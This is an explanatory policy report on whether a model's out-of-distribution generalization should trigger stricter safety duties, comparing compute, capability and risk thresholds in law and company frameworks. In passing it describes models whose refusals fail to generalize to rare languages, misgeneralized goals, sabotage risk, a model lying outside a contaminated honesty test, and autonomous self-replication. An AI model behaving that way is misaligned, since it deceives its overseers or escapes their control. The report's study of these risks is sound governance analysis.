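# Should Out-of-Distribution Generalization Trigger Stricter AI Safety Requirements?

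## What does it mean to tie safety requirements to generalization?

AI safety requirements are duties that laws or company policies place on the people who build and run AI models. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft, or report accidents to a regulator. These duties take time and money, and most models are fairly harmless, so few people want to impose every duty on every developer. Lawmakers and companies instead set a threshold, which is a measurable condition that triggers stricter duties when a model meets it. Most current thresholds are based on how much computation was used to train the model or which dangerous things it can do.

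Out-of-distribution generalization is how well a model performs on problems different in kind from anything in its training data. The reason for using it as a trigger is that no list of dangers is ever complete for a model that solves new problems, so testers may miss one that nobody thought of. When a model only repeats what it has seen, they can list the dangerous things in its training data and check them one by one.

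### Measurement, cut-off and duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. A regulator compares a quantity, such as training computation, with a value, such as 10²⁶ operations, and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Every threshold is therefore an if-then rule with a measurement, a cut-off and a duty. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) applies the same structure to weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability in advance, and only models that have it need extra protections, which avoids the expense for other models.

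A rule of this kind can fail because the measurement misses the danger, the cut-off is too high, or the duty it imposes doesn't address the harm. The generalization proposal replaces only the measurement. Someone still has to choose the cut-off and decide what a developer must do after crossing it.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the standard account of the options in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which distinguishes thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training; the European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses 10²⁵. Developers can count operations easily and forecast the total before training starts. But compute is only indirectly and loosely linked to harm. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. Koessler and colleagues would therefore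 use compute only as a first filter for models that need a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026) also keeps compute thresholds as a first filter, but argues that they do not govern what happens to a model after training.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. This is closer to the harm, and Koessler and colleagues recommend it as the main trigger for additional safety measures. But it is still a proxy, because the danger of an ability also depends on how many malicious people can access the model and how well society has prepared for them.

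Risk thresholds directly limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the risks of an AI model nearly as reliably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends using risk thresholds mostly to help set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how an ability could lead to harm, estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and takes that estimate into account when setting the capability threshold.

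A generalization threshold would be one more proxy in this chain. It is attractive because capability thresholds work only for abilities that someone has identified and built a test for, and a model that generalizes widely may have others. Its weakness is that, unlike a capability threshold, it isn't tied to a particular harm. A system could be very good at unfamiliar puzzles and still know nothing useful about pathogens.

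The California report says that a useful threshold has to compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Compute is easy to measure, though its relevance is in doubt, while generalization is hard even to measure, as a very small example shows.

### Unseen sums, longer sums and strange sums

A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples and tasks it learned from, including any tasks it practiced through reinforcement learning (training by reward). A held-out example is one that developers kept out of training, though it may closely resemble the training examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) example differs in kind from those in the training distribution.

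Standard machine-learning theory concerns held-out examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its central assumption as a contract: the training examples and the test examples come from the same distribution. Ordinary use breaks the contract all the time. A hospital buys a diagnostic model that another hospital's records produced, or a language model meets laws and software tools that did not exist when its training ended. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution the model meets in use. Then:

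error on Q = error on the training examples + (error on P − error on the training examples) + (error on Q − error on P)

A held-out test measures the first bracket, which usually shrinks as the training set grows. The second bracket is the error added by the shift from P to Q, and testing on more examples from P does not help measure it.

Suppose a model learns to add three-digit numbers. There are 900 such numbers, which make 810,000 ordered pairs, and the developers train on 800,000 pairs and hold out the other 10,000. If 347 + 286 is held out, the training data almost certainly contain 286 + 347, which has the same answer, and 346 + 286, whose answer is one less. The model could score very well on the held-out pairs by memorizing the training sums and filling in the small gaps between them.

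No table could hold every ten-digit sum, because there are about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. These numbers are also longer than any the model has seen. The rule for adding is the same, though, so a model that learned it should still add them correctly, perhaps with a few mistakes. A third test keeps the numbers short but replaces each digit with an arbitrary symbol. The tester supplies the key and asks for the sum. The model must translate the symbols before it can use anything it learned about how ordinary numerals look.

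In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) trained a small language model, SmolLM-135M, on sums of numbers with up to six digits. It got 94.67% of unseen sums right within that range, 15.85% with seven or eight digits, and none with nine or ten. When they gave a different small model, Qwen3-0.6B, an explicit marker for each digit's column, its accuracy on sums three or four digits beyond its training range rose from zero to 34.20%. They concede that longer sums test both whether a model can represent a long numeral and whether it can add.

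They explain why held-out success proves so little with an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has a record that fits "plus" and "quus" equally well. A model's training data are also a finite record that fits more than one rule. The argument also applies to OOD tests, because a model that passes at ten digits might still fail at eleven. A generalization score therefore covers only the tested range, and a rule that relies on such a score has to specify how far testing must go.

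A requirement tied to generalization also has to define what counts as the model. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on adding pairs of numbers of every length from one digit to a hundred. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program to get the answer, and erred mainly when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Those models are no longer the frontier, but the difficulty of defining the model remains. A test of the model alone would have recorded poor generalization, even though the system people could use had very little trouble.

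The results for invented notation are the hardest to reconcile. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ordinary sums until it scored 97.17% on numerals. It scored zero on the same kind of problem when symbols replaced the digits. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, scored 93.39% on numerals and 9.59% on symbols without that training. But when De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced digits with meaningless strings of letters in *Semantic Deception*, GPT-4o got 94% right. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, which were trained to reason step by step, got 96% and 100%.

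The length of the numbers probably explains some of the gap. Yan and colleagues used numbers of up to twenty digits, whereas De Leeuw and colleagues used only five sums, with numbers of three to five digits, and repeated each ten times. Small changes also mattered within the second experiment. When the replacement symbols were words that together formed a question with a one-word answer, such as one about the capital of France, GPT-4o fell to 40% while o1 stayed at 94%. Whether a legal cut-off at 50% covered GPT-4o would therefore have depended on who wrote the test.

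All of this assumes that the tester knows what the model was trained on, which is possible in a toy experiment. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true OOD data are hard to define for large language models. It therefore uses a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which could be expected to contain no spelling mistakes, and treats misspelled stories as OOD. Nobody outside a large AI company can do the equivalent for a commercial model, whose training data may well include ten-digit sums and puzzles in made-up notation. The label "OOD" also doesn't specify what has changed. In reinforcement learning, an OOD test may alter the starting situation, what the system observes, how its surroundings respond, or what earns a reward, according to *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

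### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, is the best-known attempt to measure generalization itself. Chollet separates skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A high score doesn't show how the system acquired its skill, and a developer with enough data or built-in knowledge can produce a high score on almost any fixed task. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, says developers can "buy" levels of skill this way, which masks the system's own ability to generalize.

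Chollet's formal definition has several terms, but its core is a ratio, averaged over a range of tasks:

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the solution is from what the training examples reveal. Priors are the knowledge built into the system from the start, and experience is the relevant data it has received since. Suppose one model needs 800,000 worked sums to learn to add ten-digit numbers, and another needs fifty. They end up equally skilled, but the second is far more intelligent by this measure.

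*On the Measure of Intelligence* also sorts generalization into levels. The lowest is no generalization, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe from a complete table of positions. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as the unseen three-digit sums. Broad generalization means handling a wide family of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that could make coffee in a kitchen it had never entered. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Ten-digit addition doesn't fit neatly into these levels. It is out of distribution for the small model, but it is still one narrow task, and success at it would fall far short of broad generalization. A model could easily meet a threshold based on a single OOD test without generalizing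 broadly.

Chollet also distinguishes problems that are new only to the system from problems that are new to its developers as well. This distinction bears more directly on safety, because developers can prepare safeguards for problems they know about, but when a system solves a problem that is also new to them, it does something nobody had prepared for.

Even so, skill and efficiency can both be dangerous. A model that has memorized a lot of virology may help a poisoner without generalizing. The ratio is also hard to write into a regulation, because its denominator consists of facts about training that only the developer has.

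### Three different proposals

People who want to link safety requirements to generalization can mean quite different things, and two of the versions come close to being opposites.

One reading is that duties should become stricter when a model's abilities generalize far. On this view, a model that can add in an invented notation deserves more scrutiny than one that can only add in numerals, because it is more likely to have abilities that no test covered. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has published a related proposal. It recommends sorting AI systems by capability into tiers of increasing potential risk, with stricter standards for each higher tier.

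An older tradition in safety engineering instead places stricter duties on systems that generalize badly. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, discusses safety integrity levels, which grade how reliable a safety function must be, and argues for testing OOD performance. A brittle system works well within certain bounds and poorly beyond them. Lohn argues that developers of neural networks cannot count on either the good performance within the bounds or the poor performance beyond them. The concern here is a diagnostic model that fails unnoticed in a new hospital, and the duty applies to a particular use of the system. A rule about far-reaching ability would not cover the small model that scored zero on ten-digit sums, but Lohn's approach would require close scrutiny of that model if a bank proposed to add long numbers with it. A government could adopt both rules without contradiction,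 as long as it did not base them on the same score.

The remaining version makes requirements stricter when a model's abilities carry over to new situations further than its safe behavior does. Suppose developers train a model, mostly in English, to refuse requests for help with weapons. If someone asks in a rare language and the model understands the request, knows the answer and gives it, then its ability has carried over to that language but its refusal has not. In a related failure, called misgeneralization, a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. This kind of rule would not add requirements for a model whose safe behavior carried over as far as its abilities. It could add them for a fairly limited model whose safe behavior carried over less far than its abilities. Applying the rule would require measuring safe behavior in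 unfamiliar situations as well as abilities, which are already difficult to measure there.

The main question is whether a model's ability to generalize should itself trigger stricter safety requirements. The strongest alternative is to base requirements on how far a model's abilities extend beyond its safe behavior, because this targets the failure people fear and does not penalize a model merely for doing new tasks well.

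## What triggers stricter duties in law?

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute as the main trigger for their strictest rules on advanced AI. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the two states.

| Law | Compute cut-off | Main duties above it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025 |
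| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; large companies also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Developers of less capable general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

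The American laws also take account of a company's size. Under SB 53, only a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same revenue figure when it amended the RAISE Act in 2026.

The EU also amended its law in 2026, through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but kept the compute threshold at 10²⁵, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. California may revise its threshold sooner, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

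A legal duty can be unclear even when the cut-off that triggers it is clear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason. Measuring the model better would not reduce that uncertainty.

### How close EU law comes to a generalization test

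The EU AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, a developer can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do.

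The definition changes as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations may be far behind the best models of late 2026, and its developer would then have a decent argument for an exemption. The developer might cite poor results on unfamiliar tasks, but that evidence would be fairly weak on its own, since memorized knowledge can also be dangerous.

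The Act's other relevant term is "generality". These rules cover only general-purpose models. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* requires such models to show "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This tests breadth, so a model that practiced a thousand kinds of task in training could pass and still fail at a new kind. In practice, the Commission again relies on compute. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

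EU law comes closest to a generalization test in its rules for models below the cut-off. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate such a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the cut-off. Annex XIII, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The first are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. Later criteria include the number of business users and several measures of capability, one of which is the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks".

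This resembles Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A model that could add in an invented notation after seeing fifty worked sums would presumably count as adaptable. But the Annex doesn't specify whether the model should learn from examples in its instructions or through further training, which are very different abilities. It also doesn't require the tasks to lie outside the training distribution. A task could count as "new" because the model has never been scored on it, even if the training data contain thousands of similar tasks. The Annex sets no test or passing score for adaptability, which the Commission has to weigh along with the other criteria on the list.

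The Commission could make the criterion more precise without a new statute. Article 51 requires it to update the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. It would do so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can veto. The Commission could plausibly add a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks this way, as one indicator of high-impact capabilities.

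SB 53 uses similar words, but only to define the "foundation models" it covers. These must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The law imposes no duties for such a model unless it was also trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. So none of the three laws uses OOD generalization as its sole trigger, and only the EU's uses anything like it to help decide which models face stricter duties.

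### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute has a practical advantage that no test of ability can match, which is that a developer knows the figure before the model exists. For most language models, a good estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's cut-off. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the cut-off. The developer can calculate this when it plans the run.

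A regulator could check a developer's figure for training compute against its computing bills, without access to the model or to trade secrets about its data. One Nvidia H100, a common chip in AI data centers, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job, so 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations.

Some duties are of little use if they take effect late. For example, a developer that has to protect a model from theft should already be doing so during training. The AI Act accordingly requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the cut-off, which may be well before training ends. Developers can't test the finished model on unfamiliar problems until training ends, so a generalization threshold would take effect later, unless they tested partly trained models or predicted the results.

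The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against this approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold will soon single out the wrong models. For example, Llama 3 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

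Llama 3 8B, the better model, has about a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters but took about a fifth of the compute to train. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the formula above gives about 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. A fivefold drop within a year is still enough to move many models across a legal threshold.

Hooker's other objections have held up. Developers can improve a model after its main training run by letting it reason for longer before it answers or by giving it tools, which adds little or nothing to its training compute. For example, the version of Gemini that could run code had little trouble with hundred-digit sums as a result. It is also unclear what compute to count when a developer trains one model on the output of another, or builds a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Compute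 also predicts a model's average error on text quite well, but it predicts particular abilities much less reliably.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also want to use compute only as a first filter, not to determine which safeguards a model needs. On this view, the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and the testing then shows that the model is harmless.

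That reply covers models that the threshold catches by mistake, but not dangerous models that it misses. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a partial answer. Better methods help the biggest developers too, so the largest training runs should usually produce a new dangerous ability first. Regulators who watch those runs would get some warning before smaller developers could reproduce the ability. But they would have to act on the warning, since a smaller model with the same ability might never reach 10²⁶ operations.

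Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with several measures of risk. The EU's law already has some of this flexibility because it lets regulators designate models and update the thresholds. Evidence of generalization would be easier to add to such an index than to use in place of compute. It could identify models that are unusually capable for their size, the kind Hooker says compute thresholds miss, while regulators would still use the operation count to decide which training runs to watch.

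### What the autumn 2026 proposals would measure

The United States had no general federal law on frontier AI safety at the end of November 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that legislation had largely stalled but might move once Democrats took control of Congress in January. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on government review of frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) described it as a voluntary collaboration, and PPC Land reported that the final text cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft.

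The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, whatever its level of ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of these measures. Mascellino reports no cut-off for what counts as a frontier model. This matters less than it would in a statute because the accord creates no legal requirements and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. If Congress wrote these measures into law, which may eventually make sense according to the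 accord, it would have to define "frontier model".

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft based the decision to block a model on expected harm, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. This is a risk threshold, and as Koessler and colleagues pointed out, nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. A government that had to prove the danger before acting might therefore seldom be able to act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might even make dangerous releases legally harder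 to stop than they already were, and judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

Six weeks later, in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward a different outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule for pacing the frontier as a whole. In a June essay, he had called for mandatory testing of models "above a compute threshold", in the words of an unofficial summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The newer speed limit and pacing rule depend on capability instead.

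The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. The passage that proposes it gives no measure of "significantly greater". A law would need one, and would also have to specify which earlier model to compare the new one with. Suppose a company improves its model in six small steps. If the law compares each version with the one before, every step may be too small to start a waiting period. If it compares each version with the last one that completed a waiting period, the third or fourth step might start another.

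The definition affects how much the rule achieves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. If only large jumps counted, the delay would presumably be shorter. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei also credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability based on prediction error. A limit based on such a measure could supply the missing number.

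Amodei's pacing rule, as Parekh summarizes it, would stop a company from training or deploying a model above a set level of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. This comes fairly close to basing requirements on the gap between a model's abilities and its safe behavior, though it also counts security, such as protection against theft. Lifland would rather cap how much compute companies can spend on AI research and development. Given the state of the science, Lifland expects contested judgment calls about whether a model is too dangerous will be hard to avoid. Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds disagree in much the same way about whether to limit what matters directly or something regulators can count.

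Congress may also decide whether the state thresholds survive. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes him with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Under that arrangement, a state could try its own generalization test while the federal rule relied on something else.

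## What triggers stricter safeguards in AI companies' own frameworks?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, usually for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR's list of the threats each company covers does not include generalization.

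Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, before SB 53 required large developers to have them. Compute matters much less in the frameworks than in the statutes. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it explains that its main policy "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

That main policy is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The table compares some of their thresholds with those of Meta, xAI (which develops the Grok models) and Magic (a startup that builds coding models). The Google DeepMind and Meta entries follow the wording METR quoted in December 2025, and the xAI entry follows its August 2025 framework.

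| What the trigger measures | Threshold | How the company decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to an attacker | OpenAI: real help for a novice making a known biological or chemical threat | Benchmarks and expert tests | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Help to an attacker | Google DeepMind: help for attackers of low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Early-warning tests and a wider risk assessment | Measures to reduce the risk |
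| Help to an attacker | Meta: unique help in carrying out a catastrophic attack | Assessment against written attack scenarios | Meta stops development if it cannot reduce the risk |
| Automation of AI research | OpenAI: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | No test specified | Security controls |
| Benchmark score | Magic: above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark | The score | A full set of tests for dangerous abilities |
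| Benchmark score | xAI: dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of lying under pressure | The score | xAI may release the model |
| Jump over an earlier model | Anthropic: clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | The company's judgment | A report on the risk of sabotage by the model |

### Help for attackers and faster AI research

A threshold for help to attackers compares what people can do with the model to what they could have done without it, so whether a model crosses the threshold depends on what "without it" means. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. In its 2025 wording, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. Suppose a free model already teaches novices to grow a dangerous virus, and a company builds another that teaches it equally well. The new model crosses OpenAI's threshold, but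 it may not cross Meta's, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

None of these thresholds depends on how a model acquired its knowledge, so a model that recites a lab manual from memory could meet one. A test of generalization might miss such a model.

Companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group approves the account of how each ability could lead to harm. Google DeepMind (2025) combines early-warning tests with a broader analysis of the model, then decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added a new kind of threshold for some domains, the Tracked Capability Level. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new levels an improvement but objects that the framework still relies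 on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Judgment plays an even larger part in the thresholds for AI research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. If AI tools doubled every researcher's output but experiments still had to wait for chips, progress might speed up by only a third, and the model would stay below the threshold.

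This quantity is the pace of a whole field, which depends on chips, staff and management as well as on the model, so testing the model alone can't measure it. It becomes visible only after the model has been in use for some time. A company that wants to act earlier has to guess from weaker signs, such as how well the model completes research tasks.

### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

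Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time required that, if a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company explain in writing the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

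When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The report was due whether or not Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so misjudging whether it had would have done less damage.

This kind of trigger compares a model with its predecessor, so it doesn't require knowing which abilities are dangerous. Like a generalization threshold, it can flag a model whose new abilities nobody has identified. But it doesn't distinguish a model that improved because it was trained on more kinds of tasks from one that handles unfamiliar tasks better. The phrase "clearly exceeding" is also as vague as the wording of Amodei's proposed waiting period.

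Anthropic's original policy called for a safety buffer, so that testers would notice a dangerous ability while a model was still more than a sixfold increase in scale away from having it. In October 2024 the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict how far a model was from a dangerous ability with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It judged the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

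The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite introduced published safety goals and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. A company that reports on every model has less need for a sharp line between models, but outsiders then have fewer firm promises to hold it to.

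### Thresholds set by benchmark scores

Most companies use benchmarks as evidence but have people make the final judgment. METR identifies xAI and Magic as the two that rely heavily on the scores themselves.

Under Magic's policy, once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, the company would have to put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place before much further development or a public release. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new problems from programming contests, so testers can use only problems that appeared after a model's training data ended, whose answers the model is unlikely to have memorized. Leading models from other companies had passed 50% by early 2025.

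Magic's LiveCodeBench threshold is the closest any of the companies came to a trigger that a model could not set off by memorization. But the new problems are still contest problems, written in the same style as the old ones and often solvable with the same techniques, so few of them are out of distribution even though they are held out. LiveCodeBench also covers only programming, so a model that was skilled in virology but poor at programming would have stayed below the threshold.

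xAI's August 2025 framework set limits on models' behavior. A model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as questions about making biological weapons, and be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. These limits did not become stricter for more capable models. The framework's introduction describes the thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize", which gives the company considerable discretion over whether to apply them.

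METR's template for these policies uses simple benchmarks only as conservative tripwires, which should go off too early rather than too late. If a model does badly on an easy biology test, a company can reasonably skip the expensive laboratory trials with human novices. If the model does well, the company still doesn't know whether it is dangerous and has to run the trials.

Contamination, meaning test questions or close copies of them in the training data, is a bigger problem for a limit like xAI's than for a tripwire like METR's. A tripwire uses a test of ability, and contamination raises the score, so the tripwire goes off early and the company does some unnecessary testing. A limit like xAI's uses a test of good behavior, and contamination makes the model look better behaved than it is. A model that had seen MASK in training could pass and still lie elsewhere.

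### Where the thresholds require something new

None of the thresholds above makes OOD generalization a condition in its own right. A model that excelled only at strange puzzles would cross none of the ability thresholds, except perhaps the one for a jump in ability over an earlier model. But several companies' thresholds do require novelty within a particular domain, usually at the strictest level.

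OpenAI's framework is the clearest example of stricter safeguards for models that can do something new and dangerous. Its High level for biology and chemistry covers help for novices with known threats, which a model could provide by recalling what others have written. The Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. For cyberattacks, the Critical level also requires previously unknown flaws or new attack strategies. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

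Other companies draw a similar distinction between known and novel weapons. Microsoft rates a model medium if it gives an expert some help with a known weapon, and high if it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel one. Meta lists novel biological weapons and the spread of known ones as separate outcomes. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it revised in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old threshold covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish.

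In these documents, "novel" means new to the world, not necessarily unlike the training data. A model may find a web browser flaw that nobody knew about by using a method described in many published write-ups. That is new and dangerous, but it doesn't take the model far beyond its training. The reverse also happens when a model works out a technique that every specialist knows but its training data omitted. The first case is clearly worse for safety, so "novel" is probably a better word for the companies to use than "out-of-distribution."

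Autonomy also requires generalization. An agent that attacks a network from start to finish will meet settings, error messages and defenses that its developers did not anticipate, and must handle them without asking anyone. Magic's policy covers "autonomous replication and adaptation", which METR describes as a model copying itself across servers, managing its own deployment and earning money to keep going. A model probably couldn't do all that from memory, but a tester who watches it succeed doesn't learn how unfamiliar the obstacles were.

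### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented recent case of a model going through one of these processes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High.

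Under the definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI tightened safeguards on Astra before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypted the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. In practice, then, the trigger was doubt, which a model that handles unfamiliar problems well will tend to cause sooner because testers have more possible abilities to rule out.

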